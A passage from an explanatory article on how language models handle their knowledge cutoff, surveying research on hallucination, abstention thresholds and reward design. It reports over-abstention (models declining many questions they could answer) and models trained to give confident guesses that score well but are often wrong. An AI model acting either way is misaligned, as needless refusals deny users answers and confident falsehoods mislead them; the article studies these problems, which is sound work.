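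GPT-OSS-120B had the opposite problem. It answered about 68% of the questions about news from after its measured cutoff, and by the same calculation those answers averaged only 0.28 out of 2. It also recalled earlier news poorly, though it did well on academic subjects. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at its highest reasoning setting.

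Further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events from 2025 and got all of them wrong. Other developers trained that model on more text to make PLLuM, which earned at least partial credit on about 47 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, so it must have attempted far more than 15. The rest of its replies, about 81%, scored zero.

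### Claims to know and answers that show it

Qian and colleagues test models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy and require an answer even when a model says it doesn't know. They first ask for the value alone, with four options for a number or three for an interest-rate decision. In a separate prompt, they list each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and the value given as a best guess, so the model has to pick a value and say whether it knows it.

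Some of these questions are easy to guess. For 47% of the numerical facts, knowing the previous month's value would be enough to pick the right option, so Qian and colleagues exclude those facts when they measure accuracy. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so for its decisions they average the separate accuracies for rises, cuts and unchanged months. This leaves 1,340 "controlled" facts, on which guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

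| Model | Correct (controlled facts) | Claims to know (all facts) | Disclaimed before measured cutoff | Disclaimed after it | Measured cutoff | Claims end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 46% | 100% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 57% | 96% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 60% | 97% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 22% | 78% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

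The difference between GPT-5's 76% and 38% is somewhat misleading because the two figures cover different sets of facts. GPT-5 chose "I do not know" for controlled facts at rates that imply it claimed to know about 45% of them, which is still far below 76%.

GPT-5's admissions of ignorance were reliable after its measured cutoff but not before it. It disclaimed every controlled fact from after the cutoff, and its guesses there were right 33% of the time, not much better than chance. Before the cutoff, it was right on 75% of the facts it disclaimed. Suppose it recalled a share *k* of those and guessed the rest with 33% accuracy. Then

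*k* + 0.33(1 − *k*) = 0.75,

which makes *k* about 0.63. By this estimate, over-abstention would have accounted for roughly five in eight of its disclaimers before the cutoff if it had declined to answer instead of guessing.

But recognising a number is easier than recalling it. GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct answer, 55.51, from four options. Someone who vaguely remembered a price in the mid-fifties could do the same and truthfully deny knowing the exact figure. The results by subject support this reading. GPT-5 was right on 59% of share prices but claimed to know only 5%. For Federal Reserve decisions, which have only three possible answers, all four models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. A user who asks an open question about a share price may lose little from such a disclaimer, because the model might not have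 produced the exact price anyway.

Models' claims about what they know are somewhat informative. GPT-5 answered correctly 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact, compared with 61% when it said it didn't. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5 both knows less about recent months and claims to know less about them. Among facts from the same period, the gap was 18 percentage points for GPT-5, 39 for GPT-4o and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

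Llama 3.3 makes the more dangerous error of claiming knowledge it lacks. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge at a substantial rate for another seven quarters, until early 2023. That endpoint is closer to its stated cutoff of December 2023 than to the point where its accuracy fell. For the period after its measured cutoff, it claimed to know 22% of the controlled facts.

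### Why Llama 3.3 has two cutoffs

Llama 3.3's estimated cutoff is more than two years later with the news questions than with the financial questions. The subject matter probably explains part of the gap. About ten outlets had covered each news story in Pęzik and colleagues' set, while far fewer pages would quote the average yen exchange rate for a particular month. Any training set also has little text about its most recent period, and this would affect obscure figures before headline news.

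The benchmarks also use different rules. PELT detects sudden drops in scores, but the scores begin in 2021, so there is little earlier performance to compare with a decline in the middle of that year. Qian and colleagues measure the decline relative to 2015–2020 scores, so a small drop is enough to cross their halfway point if the model was never far above chance.

A change in the mix of questions may have made that decline look bigger. For each month before 2021, Qian and colleagues use two economic figures, one share price and one Federal Reserve decision. From January 2021, they use twelve economic figures, four share prices and one decision, so decisions fall from one question in four to about one in seventeen. Llama 3.3 got 32% of the economic figures right, compared with 43% of all questions, so a larger share of economic figures would lower its overall accuracy even if it answered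 each type of question as accurately for 2021 as for 2020. Its measured cutoff is six months after the change.

The change can't explain everything, because GPT-5 answered the same questions and its measured cutoff matched its stated one. With a different threshold, Qian and colleagues still found a gap of six or seven quarters between Llama 3.3's measured and stated cutoffs. But the same adjustment widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so a gap of a single quarter is too uncertain to mean much.

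Knowledge also varies by country. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions about notable events since 2015, both global events and events in 22 countries. It found accuracy gaps of at least 20 percentage points between the United States and nine of the other countries, even for events before 2023, which all nine models' training data should have covered. A model can therefore state its cutoff accurately and still know little about recent events in Ethiopia or Papua New Guinea.

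### Asking a model to forget

Financial researchers often test forecasting by giving a model a past date and asking what will happen next. The test works only if the model can ignore what it learned about later events. Qian and colleagues checked whether a model can do this by adding an instruction to assume that today was the last day of the previous month and to answer as it would have then.

The instruction changed what most of the models claimed but hardly affected their answers. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome in advance fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims instead rose from 37% to 46%. The denials aren't necessarily dishonest, because the researchers had asked the models to imagine an earlier date, but they aren't evidence of what a model knows. For example, GPT-5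 "predicted" Intel's January price as 55.51 after being told that it was the end of December 2020.

A stricter instruction can have more effect. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked three older models to give share prices a year after an imagined date. They tested only prices the models could recall when asked directly, and counted an answer within 3% of the real price as a leak. When the prompt only set the date, GPT-4o leaked 86.56% of the time. When the prompt also told it not to use later information, the rate fell to 7.15%.

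GPT-4o's forecasts did not improve as its leak rate fell. Their average distance from professional analysts' predictions rose from about $72 to $491, which was more than most of the shares cost at the time. The model seems to have avoided the correct price by giving an implausible one. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. Its leak rate fell from 36.21% to 5.91%, while its distance from the analysts rose only from about $78 to $85.

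These results don't contradict Qian and colleagues' findings, because their instruction set a date without forbidding later knowledge. GPT-5 also had to choose from four listed prices, so it couldn't give a number far outside their range. The stricter wording doesn't work for every task. GPT-4o leaked slightly more with it (86%) than without it (82%) when asked to list notable research papers from before a given date.

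How far the imagined date falls before an event also matters. Liu and colleagues asked for the exact dates of unexpected events that had not yet happened in the scenario, so the right response was to decline. With no extra instruction, GPT-4o gave the real date 67.3% of the time when the scenario was set a week before the event and 12.1% when it was set a year before.

### When nobody mentions the limits

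Pęzik and colleagues instruct models, "If you don't know the answer, simply write 'I don't know'." They also ask for no additional comments, so a model can't name its cutoff or add a caveat. Qian and colleagues include "I do not know this value" among the answer choices. Both benchmarks therefore show what models disclose when prompted. People seldom tell a model that it may admit ignorance in normal conversation, so a 99% refusal rate under these conditions may not carry over.

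Almeida and colleagues tested models in conditions closer to normal use. Their prompt contains the question, sometimes the country, and a request to reply in the form "Answer: your answer", with no suggestion that the model might not know. Most of the nine models still refused more questions about 2023–2025 than about earlier years. But some events in that period happened before some models' cutoffs, so the refusals include both questions a model could have answered and ones it couldn't. The answer format also leaves little room for a hedge, and a second model graded each reply only as correct or incorrect, counting refusals as incorrect. The results therefore don't show how often a model answered with a warning that it might be out of date.

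The refusals didn't always reflect missing knowledge of recent events. Sabiá-3, a model trained mainly on Brazilian data, refused unusually often even for years before its cutoff. Qwen 2 72B refused questions about a country more often in that country's language than in English, although the questions covered the same events.

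## Why common rewards teach models to guess

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses that earn above-average rewards. The scoring rule therefore determines when guessing earns a higher reward on average than saying "I don't know". The most common rule gives a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know", so guessing earns more on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

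### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns *r* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. Answering beats abstaining when this is more than *r*, which rearranges to

*p* > (*r* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, which is *c*/(1 + *c*) if abstaining earns nothing. The table applies this threshold to the invented rail regulator, whose chair at the cutoff has a 73% chance of still being in office fifteen months later. The last column is based on the same assumption that the post changes hands every four years on average.

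| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer threshold | Expected reward for naming the chair | Better choice | Answering pays until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.73 | Answer | Always |
| 1 | 50% | 0.46 | Answer | 2.8 years after the cutoff |
| 3 | 75% | −0.08 | Abstain | 14 months after the cutoff |

With no penalty for a wrong answer, a model should keep naming Maria Lindqvist even decades later, when she has almost certainly left, but a penalty of 3 should make it stop after about fourteen months.

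A developer can also set a 75% threshold by giving a reward of 0.75 for abstaining and no penalty for errors. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward for answering is *p* − τ, so the threshold is τ. They point out that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it estimates its own chance of being right accurately. A model that puts its chance at 95% when the true figure is 73% will answer under every penalty in the table.

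In one common training method, the model writes several responses to the same question, and an algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average and discourages those that score below it. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a hard question, of which two abstain, one is right and five are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and the other responses earn 0, the average reward is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above average, and the other seven responses are each 0.125 below it. The six guesses get a total push of +0.25 and the two abstentions get −0.25, so the model learns to guess more, although five of its six guesses were wrong. If each wrong answer earns −1 instead, the average falls to −0.5, the guesses get a total of −1 and the abstentions get +1, so the model learns to abstain more.

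If all the guesses are wrong and errors carry no penalty, every response gets a reward of zero. Equal rewards provide no signal for changing the model's behavior, so a model that guesses on questions it always gets wrong keeps guessing.

### A date earns nothing

Rewarding a model for abstaining doesn't give it a reason to disclose its knowledge cutoff. Suppose a program checks whether a reply contains the name of the current chair. "Maria Lindqvist" and "Maria Lindqvist was chair as of June 2025, when my training data ends" both earn 1 point if she is still chair and lose *c* if she isn't. Adding the date doesn't change the reward at any value of *p*, *c* or *r*, so this reward gives the model no reason to include it. If the developer also penalises long replies, adding the date lowers the reward.

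A stricter penalty can even reduce disclosure. At a penalty of 3, the best response to the question about the chair is to abstain, which withholds both the name and the date.

A grader could instead judge whether the dated statement is true as written. If the model has a 90% chance of recalling the June 2025 chair correctly, the dated statement has a 90% chance of being true, while the undated name has about a 66% chance of being current. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points for the dated statement and about −0.36 for the undated one. Answering would then score better than abstaining only if the model included the date. Such a grader would need reference answers for past and present, and a rule against safe but useless dates, since a model could otherwise earn points by reporting who held the post in 1990.

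### Why base models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of guessing, and it covers both pre-training and what follows it. The paper defines hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

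Their analysis of pre-training turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Then use the language model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

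error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ.

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut and their total probability in the training text. It is a weak measure of miscalibration. Pre-training tends to keep it small, because if the model gave those statements too much or too little probability overall, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions.

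A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. If the model can't tell the right date from the others, it sorts dates wrongly nearly half the time, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the model's sorting error is low and the bound permits a low error rate.

For facts with no pattern, the bound depends mainly on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts terms that shrink as the data grows. With 364 possible wrong dates per birthday, the 20% bound falls to about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million, before subtracting δ. Models are probably more prone to these errors on recent facts than on old ones, since recent facts appear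 less often in the training text.

The result holds even if the training text contains plenty of "I don't know", but only for calibrated models, meaning those with a small δ. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise declined would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Rare facts do not explain every hallucination. Models often make up references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues allow for this by treating a poor internal representation of a subject as a separate cause of error.

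### Exams with no penalty

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pre-training left it guessing, but Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks discourage this. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other guesses, the guesser can expect a higher score on a benchmark that counts only right answers. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the preference for guessing also affects how models are developed.

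*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade chatbot replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair response that may contain factual errors gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so an admission of ignorance could score below a partly false answer.

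They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show scores calculated by applying penalties to the published percentages.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

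o4-mini was more accurate but made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. By abstaining, GPT-5-mini had avoided about 56 errors per 100 questions and given up about 6 right answers. If the two runs are comparable, roughly one in eleven of its abstentions was on a question it would have answered correctly.

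If each wrong answer had lost one point, even GPT-5-mini would have scored higher by declining every question. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered, below the 50% needed to break even.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule with each question. In the 2025 version, the instruction gives a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for errors. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.) The 2026 version mostly states a reward for abstaining instead. They call this an open rubric. A model could then abstain unless the rule favours guessing, as students do in exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. They want the rule added to established benchmarks because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

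In a test on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 used a simple method to reduce errors. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, this lowered all four models' accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its average score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

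With the rule in the prompt, the method improved scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, however, the researchers changed the method so that the models picked the better of two answers. The models had no reason to abstain in that test, so it doesn't show that they can abstain without losing accuracy.

Stating the rule also helped without the double-checking. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered only once, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

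Smaller open models follow the stated threshold much less well, if at all. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation and at release. The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and stated the credit for abstaining. In half the tests, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 trivia questions.

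| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | 50%, with added line | 90%, with added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Phi-4 | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

The added line changed the models' behaviour far more than the threshold did. With the line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the 12 versions' average abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. In eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the change ranged from −0.6 to +4.8 points. Other wording also affected abstention. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%.

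A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but this can't explain the results for Mistral-7B or Phi-4, or why the 12 versions abstained *less* at the higher threshold when the prompt lacked the added line. On average, the versions broke the rule on 13.5% of questions whatever their confidence, for instance by declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, which would make some of these reversals consistent with the rule.

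Models that abstained often also declined many questions they could have answered correctly. With the added line and a 50% threshold, the released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told it never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. About 155 of the abstentions were therefore over-abstentions, though a model that couldn't tell which ones would still have been right to decline all 483, because 32% is below the threshold.

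Moon also tried to remove the need for models to judge their own accuracy. He showed each of the 12 versions its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, a model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and withhold it under a 90% one. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, the versions averaged 0.037. Some also relied on their own assessment of the answer, so the test doesn't fully isolate how they handle the rule. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points.

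This is a problem for anyone who expects a sentence in a prompt to make today's models decide well. It doesn't refute the argument for open rubrics, which is that developers would train models to follow the stated rule once leaderboards rewarded that. The largest model Moon tested has 32 billion parameters, and the much more capable models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold, though not enough. His results show that a benchmark should vary the threshold and check that decisions change with it, since a model can abstain 90% of the time without using the threshold.

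### Does honesty training make new scoring unnecessary?

Developers can also train models to admit ignorance and accept the lower accuracy. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) thinks this partly makes up for bad scoring but can't replace changing the benchmarks, which he calls necessary but not sufficient. His examples of such scoring are MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, none of which gives credit for abstaining. On a question with four options, a random guess earns an average of 0.25 points and an abstention earns none. None of the four benchmarks is among the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, so the two reviews together suggest that the problem is widespread.

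Ravikumar also draws on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that always answer and give consistent answers to every rewording of a question. Such a system must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including some in basic arithmetic, unless it can work out when to abstain. He concedes that current language models don't meet the theorem's consistency condition. In any case, the theorem concerns the need to abstain, not whether leaderboards must reward abstention. His claim that reform is necessary therefore rests on developers' incentives.

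GPT-5-mini is evidence against the strong form of that claim. OpenAI released it even though it left 63% of SimpleQA unanswered and scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, and the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also acknowledges that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Developers can evidently choose to accept somewhat lower scores. Better scoring would remove that penalty, which matters most to developers who need a high ranking to attract users.

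Honesty training hasn't solved the problem either. Ravikumar cites an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

His own proposal is to score right, wrong and abstaining replies separately, publish abstention rates and calibration measures alongside accuracy, and break the results down by model capability. It covers only questions with short, definite answers and leaves open how to score partial answers. Kalai and colleagues also call their division of replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple, and would like future tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Neither set of reforms, as it stands, would reward a model for adding its cutoff date to an answer.

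New leaderboard scores also wouldn't directly change the rewards used in training. Ravikumar distinguishes the scores from the rewards but notes that they overlap when a benchmark is also used for training, as with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. He describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model on GSM8K, then gave it requests that required a software tool it didn't have. The training involved no tools, yet afterwards the model more often acted as if it had one.

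Ravikumar argues that the reward taught the model to always produce an answer. That can't be the whole cause, because Yin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they prompted a model to reason at length, without further training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models trained to reason were worse at abstaining.

### How preferences favour confident wording

Preference optimisation works differently, because it has no answer key. A rater who can't check who chairs the rail regulator has to judge the reply by how it reads, and a hedge may make it look weaker. Developers commonly model such choices with the formula

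probability of preferring A to B = 1/(1 + exp(−(*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ))),

where *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the rewards for the two replies. Suppose raters choose "It's Maria Lindqvist" over "I think it's Maria Lindqvist, but that may have changed" 60% of the time. The plain reply then gets a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the hedged one, whether or not she is still in office.

Accuracy may affect the reward less than confidence does. If the same raters seldom check names, they might prefer a right name to a wrong one only 55% of the time, a reward gap of 0.20. A confident reply with the wrong name would then earn about 0.2 more than a hedged reply with the right one. These percentages are invented, and real raters may check more carefully.

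Training can make a model almost always use a wording that is only mildly preferred. The usual objective is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Reaching the optimum multiplies the odds of the plain wording over the hedged one by exp(reward gap/β). If the plain wording is preferred 60% of the time and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.5¹⁰, about 58. A model that began by using each wording half the time would end up using the plain one 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum in theory, though real training stops short of it.

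The same arithmetic could favour disclosure. If 60% of raters preferred the reply that gave the cutoff date, the optimal model would include it 98% of the time. Preference optimisation can therefore reward including the date, unlike checking the name alone, but only if raters value the date or the developer asks them to.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains an early sign that post-training can damage calibration. Two of its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, and the later version was less so. The charts reflect every change between the two versions, so they can't show how much of the damage came from raters' preferences.

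Moon's comparison of training stages comes closer. On 500 multiple-choice questions, he subtracted a model's accuracy from the average probability it gave its chosen option, so a result of 0.10 means the model's confidence was 10 percentage points too high. The table also gives abstention rates on 1,000 trivia questions at a stated threshold of 75%, without the added line.

| Model | Overconfidence: after fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | At release | Abstention: after fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | At release |
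|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.184 | 0.262 | 0.271 | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Tulu 3 | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.274 | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.103 | 0.238 | 0.271 | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| SmolLM3 | 0.160 | 0.254 | 0.230 | 7% | 12% | 10% |

Overconfidence rose in all four models between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy barely changed. Moon found that this looked like sharpening, in which a model's probabilities become more extreme but stay in roughly the same order. For example, a model might give one option 60% and another 40%, and be right 60% of the time when it picks the first. Doubling the log-odds changes the split to 69% and 31%. The model still picks the first option and is still right 60% of the time, so it is now overconfident by 0.09.

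Sharpening is reversible. Temperature scaling, a single correction to each model's probabilities, removed most of the difference in calibration between the two stages. After preference optimisation, the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so the training had distorted the models' confidence without destroying the information in it.

More extreme probabilities didn't make the models abstain less. OLMo 3 abstained much more after preference optimisation, and all four models scored better under the stated rule, though they would have scored higher still by always abstaining. The models didn't express more confidence in words either. When Moon asked how likely their answers were to be correct, three of the four already said 90% or more at least 98% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, and preference optimisation slightly lowered those shares.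 Their verbal overconfidence must have come from an earlier stage. The models gave these estimates on request, so the results don't show whether preference optimisation removed hedges from ordinary replies. The four models are also closely related, and their preference data came from what are in effect two sources.

OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards between preference optimisation and release. Their overconfidence rose again, by 0.009 to 0.033, and their abstention rates changed by no more than about 2 points. SmolLM3's developers merged several versions of the model instead, and its overconfidence fell.

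## Training models to admit ignorance

Supervised fine-tuning can easily teach a model to write "I don't know", but it is hard to decide which training questions should get that reply. If a developer assigns it to questions the model can already answer, the model learns to withhold answers it knows.

### Labels based on the model's own mistakes

*R-Tuning* (2023) tests the model on every question in the training set before fine-tuning and compares its replies with the reference answers. Each fine-tuning example then contains the question, the reference answer and either "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

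A model trained this way still answers when it is unsure. Asked about the rail regulator, it might reply, "Maria Lindqvist. I am unsure." A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches the model to refuse instead. Models trained with it refused a very high share of unanswerable test questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning seldom refused.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that testing a model on every question to label what it doesn't know takes a lot of compute, and that the labels are tied to the checkpoint, or saved version, that was tested. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and later learns the answers to 10 of those 40. A developer who reuses the old labels will teach the new version to doubt 10 facts it knows. Fine-tuning itself may cause the same problem, because each training example that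 says "I am unsure" gives the correct answer first, and the model can learn that answer.

A label can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If the model named Lindqvist correctly when the developer tested it, the training example ends in "I am sure", and training on that example does not make the model less sure as her term runs out.

### Rewards for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs no stored labels, because the developer scores the replies the model writes during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Training therefore favours abstaining on questions where every answer the model tries is wrong. If one of the answers is right, training can favour answering instead, and the model abstained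 less often on such questions as training went on.

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training each separately on three sets of factual questions. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of the questions in TriviaQA and got 16% of its answers wrong. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it answered only 20% and got 29% of those wrong. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, an average of 84% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original models had got wrong. Declining the other 16% lost answers the original models had got right.

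A developer can encourage or discourage abstaining by changing its reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested four rewards for abstaining on two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four options plus "I don't know". The prompt included an instruction to answer only if certain.

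| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never beats guessing when the reward for abstaining is −0.5, and neither model abstained at that reward. Qwen became steadily more cautious as the reward rose. Before training, with no option to abstain, it answered 67.5% of questions correctly. At a reward of 0.3, it gave about 20 fewer right answers and about 22 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than it had before training.

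Granite was much more sensitive. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the reward rose from −0.25 to 0, and at 0.3 it declined every question. Jha and colleagues conclude that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, which fits Qwen but not Granite. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of open-ended maths problems, even when allowed to. The algorithm compared eight replies per problem, so at that rate only about one group in 400 would include an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong and never abstained.

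Jha and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning the model on examples that included some abstentions before reinforcement learning. When they replaced a random 30% of the answers in the examples with "I don't know", the final model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. When they chose the labels as in R-Tuning-R, the model did worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong. They attribute this to the high share of abstentions in those examples, about 60%, from which the model never recovered.

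The random labels roughly halved the original model's error rate, but the model that never abstained gave almost twice as many right answers. If a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, the more cautious model would score higher only if each wrong answer lost more than about 3.9 points.

### A penalty for needless abstention

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) train a model to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given. One example is a question about the value of *x*² + *y* that leaves *y* undefined. The model should decline to answer and explain what is missing. The training data labels each question as answerable or unanswerable, and the reward depends on the label.

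| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the correct explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

The model isn't given the label, so it has to choose based on how likely the question is to be unanswerable. Suppose it would get 70% of answerable questions right and correctly explain 80% of unanswerable ones. Abstaining then gives a higher expected reward only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 66%. Without the −1 penalty, the threshold would be 45%.

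Liang and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-3B, first on 4,600 worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. In the results below, the first two columns cover answerable questions and the last two cover unanswerable ones.

| Version | Right | Needlessly abstained | Abstained | Abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
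| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Removing the penalty raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 14 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy by 11 points and nearly doubled needless abstentions. Liang and colleagues say their final model preserves accuracy, because it beats the original by 8 points. But training without any unanswerable questions raised accuracy by 19 points, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about 10 points.

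Imitation alone produced a more cautious model. When Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the reinforcement-learning problems, it abstained on 78% of unanswerable questions but got only 47% of answerable ones right. Without any training, adding five sample questions and replies to the prompt, including one abstention, raised the original model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%.

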